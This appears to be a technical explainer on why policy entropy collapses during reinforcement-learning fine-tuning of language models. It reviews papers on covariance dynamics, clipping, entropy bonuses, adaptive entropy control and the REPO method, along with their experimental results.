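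Suppose the policy gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B a probability of 0.1, and only A leads to a correct answer. The average reward is 0.9, so A has an advantage of 0.1 and B has −0.9. A's log-probability is 0.220 above the average and B's is 1.978 below it. The covariance is

$$0.9^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.220 + 0.1^2 \times (-0.9) \times (-1.978) \approx 0.036$$

One step lowers entropy by about $0.036\eta$. If only B is correct, the advantages become −0.1 and 0.9, the sum changes sign, and one step raises entropy by the same amount.

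| Probability of the correct token | Entropy | Change in entropy per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.325 | +0.036η |
| 0.3 | 0.611 | +0.075η |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | −0.075η |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | −0.036η |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | −0.001η |

If a policy starts out favoring a wrong token, its entropy rises as probability shifts to the correct token, then falls as the correct token becomes dominant. If the policy already favors the correct token, its entropy only falls. This also holds for larger vocabularies when a single token is correct and already the most likely, because under the formula entropy can't rise in that case. A pretrained model is often in this position, in which case its entropy must fall as it learns. The fall slows towards the end because a nearly deterministic policy has little probability left to move.

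Training can also reduce variety among correct tokens. Suppose A and B are both correct, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a third token C is wrong, with a probability of 0.1. A and B both have an advantage of 0.1, but a policy-gradient step multiplies the advantage by the token's probability, so it raises A's logit by $0.06\eta$ and B's by only $0.03\eta$. A therefore becomes more likely relative to B, although both are equally good. Under natural policy gradient, which Cui and colleagues also analyze, both logits would rise by $0.1\eta$ and the ratio of A to B would stay at two to one. They note that this method is rarely used for language models because it takes too much computation.

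### From a table to a network

A language model doesn't store a separate logit for every token and context. It computes all of them from shared weights, so making one token likelier also changes the others. Petrenko and colleagues prove a more general result that allows for this:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a,a'\sim\pi}\big[A(a)\,L(a')\,u(a)^\top u(a')\big]$$

Here $u(a)$ is the direction in weight space that makes token $a$ more likely, and $L(a')$ is the log-probability of token $a'$ minus its average under the policy. The product $u(a)^\top u(a')$ measures how much a step that favors $a$ also favors $a'$. When the policy is a table of logits, the formula reduces to the covariance above. In a network, reinforcing a rare token can lower entropy if the same change in the weights also favors a likely one.

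Even this version covers only the update from a single position. A real batch contains many thousands of positions, and each changes the weights that all the others use. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) calls the exact entropy change intractable for large models for a similar reason, and uses the tabular formula only as a diagnostic.

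*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a paper on training agents, avoids the problem by describing what happens to the probabilities of complete answers, whatever the structure of the network:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\text{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\Big(\log\pi(y),\ \frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y)\Big)$$

Entropy over complete answers falls when likely answers gain more, in relative terms, than unlikely ones, and rises in the opposite case. The paper also derives a condition under which the gradients of wrong answers overlap so strongly with those of all other answers that an update makes every answer in the group less likely. The lost probability must then go to answers outside the group, which can raise entropy. Entropy therefore often falls steadily during training, but it doesn't have to.

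Cui and colleagues checked the tabular result by training Qwen2.5-7B on-policy with GRPO. They treated each complete answer as a single action, divided its log-probability by its length, and calculated the covariance within each group. The covariance was large while entropy fell quickly and shrank as the fall slowed, but stayed positive throughout. The experiment compares only the shapes of the two curves, so it supports the direction of the effect better than its size, although they call the match exact in their abstract.

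The covariance was larger for easy prompts than for hard ones. On easy prompts, the answers the model favors are usually right. On hard ones, its preferences are a weaker predictor of which answer will succeed, so the update tends to sharpen them less.

Training can also make a model more certain of its incorrect answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap between them. The trained model was right more often, but its confidence was a weaker sign of whether a particular answer was right.

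### A curve linking entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues also looked for a regular relationship between entropy and accuracy. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, on maths and programming problems. In each round, they sampled eight answers to each of 512 prompts and discarded a prompt's answers if all eight were right or all eight were wrong. They used no entropy bonus or KL penalty.

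Averaged over the 11 models, 73% of the total fall in entropy and 76% of the total gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. After 800 steps, the figures were 94% and 93%. Within each run, the relationship between accuracy $R$ on held-out problems and policy entropy $H$ closely followed

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the run. A larger $a$ means that accuracy rises more for a given loss of entropy. At zero entropy, the formula gives $R = b - a$, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling on what the policy can reach. In their description, training trades entropy for reward, and progress stops when there is no entropy left to trade.

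Using the curve and only the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, Cui and colleagues predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points on maths and 1.2 on programming. The errors for final accuracy were 0.5 and 1.9 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same curve fit GRPO, RLOO and PRIME, which also uses a learned reward for intermediate steps. Within the Qwen2.5 family, $a$ and $b$ changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size, so results from small models could help predict those of larger ones.

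### Does running out of entropy cause the ceiling?

A close fit doesn't show that low entropy stops accuracy from rising. In these runs, entropy falls quickly and levels off while accuracy rises quickly and levels off, so plotting one against the other will give a smooth curve whether or not either limits the other. The exponential form adds little evidence, because between 0 and 0.37 nats a straight line differs from the curve by no more than 5% of the curve's total rise. Over that range, the formula implies little more than that a run that has lost three quarters of its entropy has made about three quarters of its gains.

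The covariance result also suggests that causation runs at least partly in the other direction. A policy loses entropy because it becomes more likely to give correct answers it already favored. Accuracy could then level off because the remaining problems are too hard or because the model has little left to learn from the training data, and entropy would level off with it.

Zero entropy doesn't imply any particular accuracy, since a policy that always gives the same wrong answer has zero entropy. The value $b - a$ is the accuracy we get by extrapolating the curve from one kind of training run to zero entropy. To find out whether it is a real limit on accuracy, researchers have to change entropy and see whether accuracy still follows the curve.

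Jin and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using an entropy bonus whose strength adjusted automatically to keep entropy near its starting value of 0.366. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| | Entropy | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.366 | 20.4% |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| GRPO with adjustable bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% |

Cui and colleagues' formula, fitted to the first two rows, predicts 25% accuracy at an entropy of 0.309, but the actual accuracy was 45.4%. The model made its full gain in accuracy while keeping most of its entropy, so in this experiment learning did not require a large loss of entropy.

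The same curve has an accuracy ceiling of 46.0%. The 19 training variants that Jin and colleagues compared all stayed below it, with accuracies between 42.2% and 45.7%, even though their final entropies ranged from 0.015 to 0.884. If running out of entropy had limited accuracy, the runs that ended with more entropy should have scored higher. The limit in this experiment more likely came from something the runs shared, such as the model or the training problems.

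Cui and colleagues' results show that training without entropy control can stop short of what a model could learn, so the curve from such training doesn't give the most that the model can achieve. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with a penalty on the few tokens that had the highest covariance. Once entropy in the uncontrolled GRPO run had leveled off, entropy in the penalized run was still more than ten times higher. The penalized run averaged 52.2% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 45.8% for GRPO. This fits the view that entropy collapse was holding the model back, although the penalty also changed which tokens the model learned from.

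Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship may not be universal, because other groups saw different entropy patterns with other starting models or with off-policy data. The curve is best read as a forecast for one training recipe. Whether losing entropy does harm is a separate question, which requires comparing runs that keep entropy with runs that lose it.

### Reusing rollouts

Some loss of entropy is part of learning, but the details of training strongly affect how fast entropy falls. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on competition maths and on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy, while those trained with strictly on-policy RLOO lost considerably less. RLOO used all the rollouts it had collected in a single update, whereas GRPO went through its rollouts twice in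 smaller batches, so most of its updates used text from an older version of the policy.

The difference between GRPO and RLOO seems to come from GRPO's repeated updates rather than its division by the standard deviation. LOOP, which combines RLOO's advantages with GRPO's repeated, clipped updates, behaved much like GRPO even though it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Jin and colleagues varied the number of updates more directly by splitting each batch of rollouts into one, two or four parts and making one update with each part. Final entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Even the run with one on-policy update per batch lost about two thirds of its starting entropy. Average accuracy on the five maths benchmarks rose only from 44.1% to 45.0%, although rewards on the training problems improved more clearly.

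The extra updates don't always lower entropy. When Jin and colleagues changed the clipping limits so that entropy rose during training, more updates per batch made it rise faster. More updates move the policy further for the same number of rollouts, so they speed up either trend. Part of the faster fall comes from more training per batch, and these experiments don't separate that from the effect of using older rollouts.

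### Clipping thresholds

With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, the upper limit mainly restrains rare tokens. A token that starts above 0.833 can't reach the upper limit because its probability can't exceed 1. For example, a token that starts at 0.9 can reach a ratio of only 1.11. Rare tokens can reach the limit, so it blocks some of the updates that would raise entropy, while updates that make a dominant token more dominant continue.

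The lower limit has the opposite effect. It stops training from pushing a rare token with a negative advantage too far down in one round, which preserves some alternatives. Jin and colleagues changed the limits one at a time:

| Clipping | Range of ratios | Final entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual limits | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.018 |
| Higher upper limit | 0.8 to 1.28 | 0.539 |
| Looser lower limit | 0.72 to 1.2 | 0.016 |
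| Tighter lower limit | 0.88 to 1.2 | 0.047 |
| No clipping | unlimited | 0.067 |

The small change to the upper limit had by far the largest effect. Removing both limits also left more entropy than the usual setting, which suggests that the upper limit removes more entropy than the lower one preserves. Numerical precision also matters, because rounding can change which tokens reach a limit.

Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every token's ratio stays within the clipping limits, the entropy at a given position can't fall by more than 20% in one round with the usual setting. This protection is weak because eleven such rounds could remove more than 90% of the entropy. Ratios can also go beyond the limits, since clipping only removes a sampled token's gradient once its ratio has crossed one, and updates to other tokens can still move that ratio further.

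### Narrow training data

Jin and colleagues also trained models on subsets of a collection of about 17,000 maths problems, and those trained on smaller subsets ended with lower entropy. Repetition could explain part of this, because a model sees each problem more often when there are fewer. To test diversity separately, they compared random subsets with subsets of the same size chosen by clustering similar problems. The clustered subsets led to lower entropy in every comparison except the one with 5,031 problems.

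Training on a narrow set of prompts gives the model many chances to reinforce the same few patterns. As it masters them, more of its training comes from prompts on which its preferred answers are already right, which are the prompts with the highest covariance in Cui and colleagues' experiment. Entropy also fell more on prompts like those used in training than on other kinds. Lower entropy didn't necessarily mean lower accuracy, since a model trained on 616 clustered problems performed about as well as one trained on the full collection.

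### Rewarded and penalized tokens

Jin and colleagues attribute entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Final entropy was 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and 0.884 when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages. When they instead ignored the gradient from a small random selection of positive-advantage tokens, final entropy rose from 0.018 to 0.058.

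One explanation is that the model samples likely tokens more often, so positive advantages mostly reinforce tokens that are already likely, while negative advantages mostly lower the probability of likely tokens. This can't be the whole explanation, because an update changes a rare token's probability by a larger factor. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the effect of one sampled token on entropy equals its advantage times the step size times a number that depends only on the token and its context. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this number is about −0.04 for the likely token and +0.36 for the rare one. If every sampled token has an advantage of +1, the average effect on entropy is zero, because the likely token is sampled nine times as often but the rare one changes entropy nine times as much in the opposite direction.

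In on-policy training, making right answers more likely moves the weights in the same average direction as making wrong answers less likely. This is because the gradient of an answer's log-probability averages to zero over answers sampled from the policy, so the average contributions from right and wrong answers must cancel. For a single prompt, the parts of the GRPO update that come from right and wrong answers therefore point in the same direction on average, provided that answer length doesn't affect their weight.

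The gap between 0.015 and 0.884 must then come from features of training that this average leaves out, such as repeated updates, clipping and the small number of answers in each group. A group of eight answers contains only a few of the tokens that the policy could have produced. Repeated steps towards those answers concentrate probability on the tokens they contain, while steps away from them spread it over everything else. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink when each batch is large and used for only one update. Jin and colleagues do not report that comparison.

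## What does an entropy bonus do, and why does it often make text incoherent?

An entropy bonus counteracts the fall in entropy by rewarding the policy for spreading out its probability. The simplest case is a single choice among $V$ tokens. Let $r(a)$ be the average reward of answers that continue with token $a$, and let $\alpha$ be the coefficient of the bonus (the $\lambda$ of the earlier formula). Training then maximizes

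$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \alpha\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one token to another can't improve the total, so $r(a) - \alpha\log\pi(a)$ must be the same for every token. Solving for the probabilities gives

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\exp(r(a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b \exp(r(b)/\alpha)}$$

The best policy is a softmax of the rewards, with $\alpha$ as its temperature. The model's original probabilities don't appear in it, so two tokens that lead to the same average reward end up equally likely, even if pretraining made one of them a million times more likely than the other.

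A KL penalty with weight $\beta$ brings the original probabilities back. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, give the best policy for a KL penalty without a bonus, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\exp(r(a)/\beta)$. With both terms, the same derivation gives

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(a)}{\alpha+\beta}\Big)$$

The first factor is the reference model sampled at temperature $1 + \alpha/\beta$, so the bonus raises the reference model's temperature. In the earlier example with 100,000 nonsense tokens, if every token has the same reward, the combined probability of the nonsense tokens is 0.1% without a bonus, 0.5% if $\alpha$ is a tenth of $\beta$, and 87% if the two are equal. Even a bonus that is tiny compared with the reward can therefore have a large effect if the KL penalty is weak.

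Many training runs have no KL penalty. In *Magistral*, a report on Mistral's first reasoning models, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe removing it because the policy moved far from the reference model anyway. They also tried using a KL penalty to control entropy and found that it mainly hindered training. Without a KL penalty, the reward is the only term in the objective that favors sensible tokens over nonsense.

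### The bonus treats all alternatives alike

Entropy depends on how large the probabilities are, not on which tokens have them. If a sensible alternative has a probability of 0.26 and a mistake has 0.04, swapping the two probabilities leaves entropy unchanged. The bonus therefore gives no information about which alternative is worth trying.

The same is true of whole answers. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, split the entropy of a policy's answers to one prompt into three parts:

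$$H = H_b(p) + p\,H_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $p$ is the pass rate, $H_b(p)$ is the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct, and the other two terms measure variety among correct and among wrong answers. At a pass rate of 5%, an extra nat of variety among wrong answers raises total entropy 19 times as much as an extra nat among correct ones.

Two policies can each be right half the time but distribute probability differently. One gives its two correct solutions probabilities of 49% and 1%, and its two wrong ones 25% each. The other gives the correct solutions 25% each and the wrong ones 49% and 1%. Both have the same entropy, but only the second regularly produces both correct solutions.

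In one set of experiments, GRPO with an entropy bonus had high entropy but low pass@k on four maths benchmarks. These runs served as a baseline for a new method and covered three models, each trained for 900 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt.

### Vocabulary size

Suppose that one token leads to a reward of 1 and all others lead to 0. Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives the good token a probability of

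$$\pi^*(\text{good}) = \frac{e^{1/\alpha}}{e^{1/\alpha} + V - 1}$$

| Coefficient | 4 actions | 150,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 98% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 13% |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 99.97% |

At $\alpha = 0.2$, the good token is 148 times as likely as any single bad one. The policy would therefore choose correctly about 98% of the time with three bad actions, but only about 0.1% of the time with 149,999 bad tokens. This policy maximizes the objective, so further training would not fix the problem.

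The good token gets half the probability when $\alpha = 1/\ln(V-1)$. This break-even coefficient is 0.91 for four actions, 0.35 for Atari's 18 joystick actions, and 0.084 for 150,000 tokens. It falls only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so a large vocabulary can't by itself explain trouble at the coefficients of 0.001 or less that language-model training often uses.

The example also assumes that one token decides the whole reward, which is rare in a long answer. If the good token raises the average reward by only $\Delta$, the break-even coefficient is $\Delta/\ln(V-1)$. At $\alpha = 0.001$, the break-even $\Delta$ is 0.012. A stray character may lower the pass rate by only one percentage point, because the model usually ignores it and carries on. That is below 0.012, so the best policy would choose a sensible token only 13% of the time, as in the table's middle row.

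This can start a feedback loop. If stray tokens later in the answer spoil 63% of attempts, a good choice now raises the expected reward by 37% as much as it did before. The bonus stays the same size, so the best policy at this position becomes flatter, which produces more stray tokens and reduces that benefit again. Once every answer in a group fails, the reward contributes nothing to the update and no longer counteracts the bonus.

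### How hard does the bonus push on unlikely tokens?

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, argue that the problem lies in the gradient of entropy itself. That gradient is

$$\nabla H = -\sum_a \big(1 + \log\pi(a)\big)\,\nabla\pi(a)$$

The factor $1 + \log\pi(a)$ grows in size as a token becomes less likely. Choose a small threshold $\delta$. At most $1/\delta$ tokens can have a probability of $\delta$ or more, so at least $V - 1/\delta$ tokens lie in the tail below it. The sum of the factors over the tail is therefore at least

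$$\Big(V - \frac{1}{\delta}\Big)\,\big|1 + \log\delta\big|$$

Qwen2.5-7B has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. With $\delta = 0.0001$, at least 142,064 of them are in the tail, each with a factor of at least 8.2, for a total of more than a million. In practice the tail is even larger, since Hu and colleagues measured that fewer than five tokens on average have a probability above one in a million. (They state the bound for any $\delta$ below 1, but it can fail for $\delta$ above $1/e$, or about 0.37. This doesn't affect the case of interest.)

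The sum doesn't measure how far training moves the tail, and Hu and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic for that reason. The actual update also depends on how the weights affect each probability. If every token had its own adjustable logit, the gradient of entropy would be

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v} = -\pi(v)\big[\log\pi(v) + H\big]$$

The factor $\pi(v)$ makes the gradient tiny for very unlikely tokens. In the running example, token A has a probability of 0.70, B 0.26 and C 0.04, and each of the 100,000 nonsense tokens has a probability of about one in a hundred million. The gradient is −0.27 for A, +0.16 for B, +0.09 for C and +0.0000002 for each nonsense token, or 0.02 for all the nonsense tokens together. A small step along this gradient mostly moves probability from A to B and C, which is what an engineer would want.

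A network can also raise entropy by shrinking the single internal state from which it computes all its logits. This shrinks all the logits together and, like a higher temperature, makes the whole tail of nonsense tokens more probable. The proposition therefore describes a real risk but doesn't predict how quickly it will affect a particular model.

In one of Hu and colleagues' runs with a coefficient of 0.05, the policy drifted until it was close to uniform over the vocabulary. The same coefficient left 99.97% of the probability on the good token in the single-choice example, but that result depends heavily on a single token deciding the reward.

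### Short and long answers

Longer answers are more likely to contain an invalid token. If one token in 10,000 is invalid, the chance that an answer contains none is 99.7% for 32 tokens, 95% for 512, 66% for 4,096 and 44% for 8,192. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to explain why an entropy bonus that works in short tasks can fail in long ones.

They tested it with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with PPO and no KL penalty. The tasks were MATH, a set of competition problems, and Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. They trained at different limits on answer length, with entropy coefficients of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and compared each run with PPO without a bonus.

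| Task and length limit | Coefficient 0.0001 or 0.001 | Coefficient 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown, 32 tokens | better than no bonus | 30.0 points worse |
| Countdown, 512 tokens | no gain left at 0.0001 | 64.1 points worse |
| MATH, 512 tokens | better than no bonus | |
| MATH, 4,096 tokens or more | worse than no bonus | worse than no bonus |

Without a bonus, accuracy rose steadily with the length limit and reached 64.12% on Countdown and 57.04% on MATH. With the strongest bonus, accuracy on Countdown was 64.1 points lower, so the model solved almost none of the problems.

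Losses at the mild coefficients were much smaller. In a separate comparison, Huang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 and the full length limits. These were 8,192 tokens for MATH, 512 for Countdown and 1,024 for a third task scored by a model of human preference.

| Task | 1.5B, no bonus | 1.5B, bonus | 7B, no bonus | 7B, bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (accuracy) | 57.04% | 56.64% | 73.52% | 73.66% |
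| Countdown (accuracy) | 64.12% | 63.20% | 72.38% | 72.60% |
| Preference task (reward) | 3.24 | 3.19 | 2.88 | 2.87 |

At a coefficient of 0.001, the bonus had little effect in either direction. It lowered accuracy in four of six cases, but always by less than one percentage point, and the 7B model scored slightly higher with it on the task with the longest answers. These results don't fit the claim by Huang and colleagues that, over long answers, a bonus over the whole vocabulary makes valid reasoning "statistically impossible", though that description does fit the results at 0.01.

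The test settings also complicate the survival argument. Huang and colleagues sampled test answers with top-p at 0.7, which removes the tail unless it holds more than 30% of the probability at a position, so stray tokens in those answers can't explain the small losses at mild entropy coefficients. If the losses are real, the damage must have happened during training, when the model sampled from the full vocabulary and learned from the resulting answers.

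The experiment also varied the length limit, not the length of the answers. A tight limit cuts off some solutions, so the task at 512 tokens differs from the task at 4,096. The crossover from gain to loss supports a link with length, but the difference in task could explain part of it.

### Visited positions and whole-answer returns

The usual entropy bonus for language models adds up the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position in the model's sampled answers. It flattens each distribution while holding the preceding text fixed, so training gives an earlier token no credit for leading to a position where the model is uncertain.

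A maximum-entropy return, as in soft actor-critic, does give that credit. The best probability of a token in context $s$ has the same form in both cases:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

With the usual bonus, $Q$ is the average reward that follows the token. With a maximum-entropy return, $Q$ also includes $\alpha$ times the entropy of everything that follows.

Suppose a solution can start in two ways. One leads to a short, predictable derivation that is always right. The other leads to 1,000 tokens of rambling, with an entropy of 0.5 nats per token, and is right 60% of the time. At $\alpha = 0.001$, the predictable start is worth 1 with either the usual bonus or a maximum-entropy return. The rambling start is worth 0.6 with the usual bonus, but 0.6 + 0.001 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 1.1 with a maximum-entropy return. The maximum-entropy return is higher for the less accurate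 start because that start leads to more entropy.

Under such a return, the largest tolerable coefficient $\alpha$ is inversely proportional to answer length. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^T$ strings of length $T$, and the best policy makes each correct string $e^{1/\alpha}$ times as likely as each wrong one. If only one string is correct, it gets at least half the probability when $\alpha$ is below about $1/(T\ln V)$. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, this limit is 0.0026 at a length of 32, 0.00016 at 512 and 0.00002 at 4,096. Having many correct strings raises the limits only slightly, by about 10% even if correct text allowed three choices at every position.

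Crediting later entropy can still be useful in other settings. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup cite studies of simulated robots in which crediting entropy over a whole episode helped, while the benefits of a direct bonus varied between tasks. A robot benefits from reaching a position with several good moves, but a language model can have many possible next tokens just because its text has stopped following the argument.

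### One coefficient with different results

The break-even calculation suggests that a suitable coefficient depends on how much individual tokens affect the reward, which differs between tasks. Rastogi and colleagues ran into this kind of problem when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with an entropy bonus. Entropy fell despite the bonus when they trained on maths problems alone, but the same coefficient made it rise excessively on a mixture of maths and programming problems.

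Rastogi and colleagues considered the bonus unstable and adjusted the upper clipping limit instead. They report that the bonus did not improve performance, but for this comparison they show only entropy curves, not accuracy scores, and do not explain why the datasets behaved differently. The reversal still shows that a coefficient tuned on one dataset can fail on another, even when the starting model is similar.

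*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a series of runs that trained Qwen3-4B as an agent to search Wikipedia. The first run had no entropy bonus, and entropy fell by more than half. Verma then tried a bonus that was too large, and entropy rose until the model wrote incoherent text.

The next run used a smaller bonus, but the book gives two conflicting results. In one table, the pressure towards collapse returned. In another, there was a slower explosion with a temporary peak in accuracy. Verma concludes that no fixed coefficient is stable, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training. A coefficient that balances it at step 50 might be too weak at step 200 and too strong at step 400.

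That explanation is plausible, since the reward gaps that oppose the bonus change as the policy improves. But two runs with a bonus can't rule out every coefficient.

### The stable window

Hwang and Hwang also calculate how strong exploration must be to prevent collapse when the reward depends on agreement between answers. To their table model of a policy with $n$ possible answers, they add a term that pulls all the answers towards equal probability. If the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it, the coefficient $c$ has two boundaries:

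$$c_{\text{lower}} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad c_{\text{upper}} = \frac{n}{4(n-1)}$$

The policy always settles on a single leading answer below the lower boundary and always becomes uniform above the upper one. With ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. Entropy bonuses also have a window between two such boundaries, calculated to be 0.10 and about 0.22 for ten answers under natural policy gradient.

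Between the boundaries, the outcome depends on where the policy starts, so this range of coefficients is not reliably safe. If one of the ten answers starts with a probability of 0.15 and the others share the rest equally, the entropy bonus prevents the policy from committing to the leading answer when $c$ is above 0.14. This threshold rises to 0.23 if the leading answer starts at 0.30, and to 0.28 if it starts at 0.50 or higher. A coefficient that would have prevented collapse early in training can therefore be too weak to reverse it later.

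The boundaries also depend on the reward. For ten answers and groups of 16, they are 0.09 and 0.24 when the reward measures agreement with the other samples, but 0.36 and 0.77 when it goes only to the group's most common answer. The second pair applies to policies with one leading answer and the rest equally likely. A coefficient of 0.3 would make the policy uniform under the first reward but fail to prevent collapse under the second.

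GRPO divides the reward's advantages by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards but leaves an entropy term in the loss undivided, so a coefficient $\alpha$ has the same effect as $\alpha\sigma$ would have without the division. For a right-or-wrong reward and large groups, the effective coefficient is $0.5\alpha$ at a pass rate of 0.5 and $0.1\alpha$ at 0.99. The bonus therefore becomes weaker relative to the reward as the policy becomes more certain.

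Hwang and Hwang showed that this division matters using a different bonus, which rewards uncommon final answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without labels on 128 maths problems, in groups of eight. With a coefficient of 0.6, fewer than 2% of problems collapsed onto one answer when the bonus was added before the division. When it was added after, 62% to 77% collapsed, about as many as without a bonus. Compared with training without a bonus, adding it before the division raised pass@32 from 0.561 to 0.710 but lowered pass@1 from 0.481 to 0.365.

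If a model's most common answer is wrong, none of these terms alone can make the right answer the most common. In the table model, training preserves the answers' order of probability if the reward and the exploration term both treat all answers alike. A verifiable reward can change that order because, unlike the bonus, it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

### When a bonus can help

An entropy bonus is most likely to work when there are few possible actions and each clearly affects the reward. With 18 joystick actions and a reward gap of 1, A3C's coefficient of 0.01 is 35 times smaller than the break-even value, and there is no long tail of meaningless moves. Hu and colleagues call the bonus a mild and useful perturbation in small action spaces, though they reject it for long reasoning.

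Short outputs help for a similar reason, as the gains on Countdown at 32 tokens and on MATH at 512 show. Answering multiple-choice questions with a single letter is closer to playing Atari games than to writing a long proof, provided that the language model already puts most of its probability on the valid letters.

The evidence for using an entropy bonus on long answers comes from very small coefficients. In the TGRL comparison on a 14B model, a coefficient of 0.0001 slightly beat plain GRPO, while 0.001 gave no clear benefit. A bonus this small may slow the early loss of variety without making unlikely tokens much more probable, but it can also be too weak to stop entropy from collapsing. Modified versions therefore restrict the bonus to plausible tokens or adjust its strength during training.

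## Can an entropy bonus be made stable?

A fixed entropy bonus works poorly because the pressure toward lower entropy that it has to offset changes during training, and because it rewards uncertainty everywhere, including among nonsense tokens and in wrong answers. Modified versions adjust the bonus's strength during training, restrict it to certain tokens, or treat right and wrong answers differently.

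### Adjusting the strength

After each batch, a controller can compare the policy's entropy with a target, then strengthen the bonus if entropy is too low and weaken it if entropy is too high. The engineer chooses a target entropy instead of a coefficient, so the same setting can work when the pressure towards entropy collapse differs between datasets or grows during a run. The adjustable bonus in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, which worked this way, preserved most of the entropy but hardly improved on GRPO's accuracy.

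Researchers disagree about the best entropy target. Some controllers aim for the entropy the model had at the start of training. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, argue that the best level may be moderately below that. Their method, adaptive entropy regularization, sets the target relative to the starting entropy, adjusts an overall coefficient to reach it, and varies the coefficient with each problem's difficulty. They report higher accuracy than their baselines on several maths benchmarks.

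The target can also change over time. *Entropy Scheduling in Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Wang, Tissue and colleagues, 2026) compares entropy to a learning rate, which engineers often hold steady and then lower towards the end of a run. In the paper's experiments, a rapid fall in entropy sped up short-term improvement, while steady entropy kept training stable. Holding entropy steady at first and letting it fall later gave the best results. The schedule also depends on the goal, such as the value of $k$ when training for pass@k.

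Rejecting samples is another way to control entropy. Entrocraft, a 2026 method, uses it to make entropy follow a chosen curve. According to the covariance result, leaving out some of the answers whose updates reinforce likely tokens or penalize unlikely ones slows the fall in entropy, and leaving out answers with the opposite effect speeds it up. The drawback is that the rejected answers still take compute to generate.

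All of these methods control average entropy, which can be the same for very different policies. A policy with 0.3 nats at every position has the same average as one with 3 nats at a tenth of the positions and zero elsewhere. A controller can therefore hit its target even when the policy's entropy is at the wrong positions.

### REPO: a bonus inside the advantage

REPO (regulated entropy policy optimization), from Petrenko and colleagues, applies the bonus by changing the advantage of each token:

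$$A'(a) = A(a) - \beta L(a), \qquad L(a) = \log\pi(a) + H$$

$L$ is the centered log-probability from the entropy formula for networks, positive for likely tokens and negative for unlikely ones. For tokens with logits of 3, 2 and 0 and $\beta = 0.1$, the change looks like this:

| Token | Probability | $L$ | Advantage if the answer got +1 | Advantage if the answer got −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
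| A | 0.71 | +0.36 | +0.96 | −1.04 |
| B | 0.26 | −0.64 | +1.06 | −0.94 |
| C | 0.04 | −2.64 | +1.26 | −0.74 |

An unlikely token gets more credit in a right answer and a smaller penalty in a wrong one.

This change is equivalent to an entropy bonus. The entropy gradient from the tail argument is $-\sum(1 + \log\pi)\nabla\pi$, and $\nabla\pi$ equals $\pi\nabla\log\pi$. Since $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero over tokens sampled from the policy, we can replace the 1 with any other constant, including $H$:

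$$\nabla H = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[-L(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\big]$$

The extra term in the advantage therefore adds $\beta\nabla H$ to the average update, exactly as a bonus with coefficient $\beta$ would. This holds only if the samples are on-policy and $\beta$ doesn't depend on which token the model drew.

The formula also shows why REPO needs only the sampled token's probability. REPO replaces a sum over the whole vocabulary with an average over samples, and it can leave out $H$ because $H$ acts only as a baseline. Training already computes the log-probability of each sampled token. An exact bonus needs the whole distribution at every position. For a 32,000-token episode and a vocabulary of 150,000, that is 4.8 billion numbers. To run the ordinary bonus on a 32-billion-parameter model, Petrenko and colleagues needed training machines with more memory.

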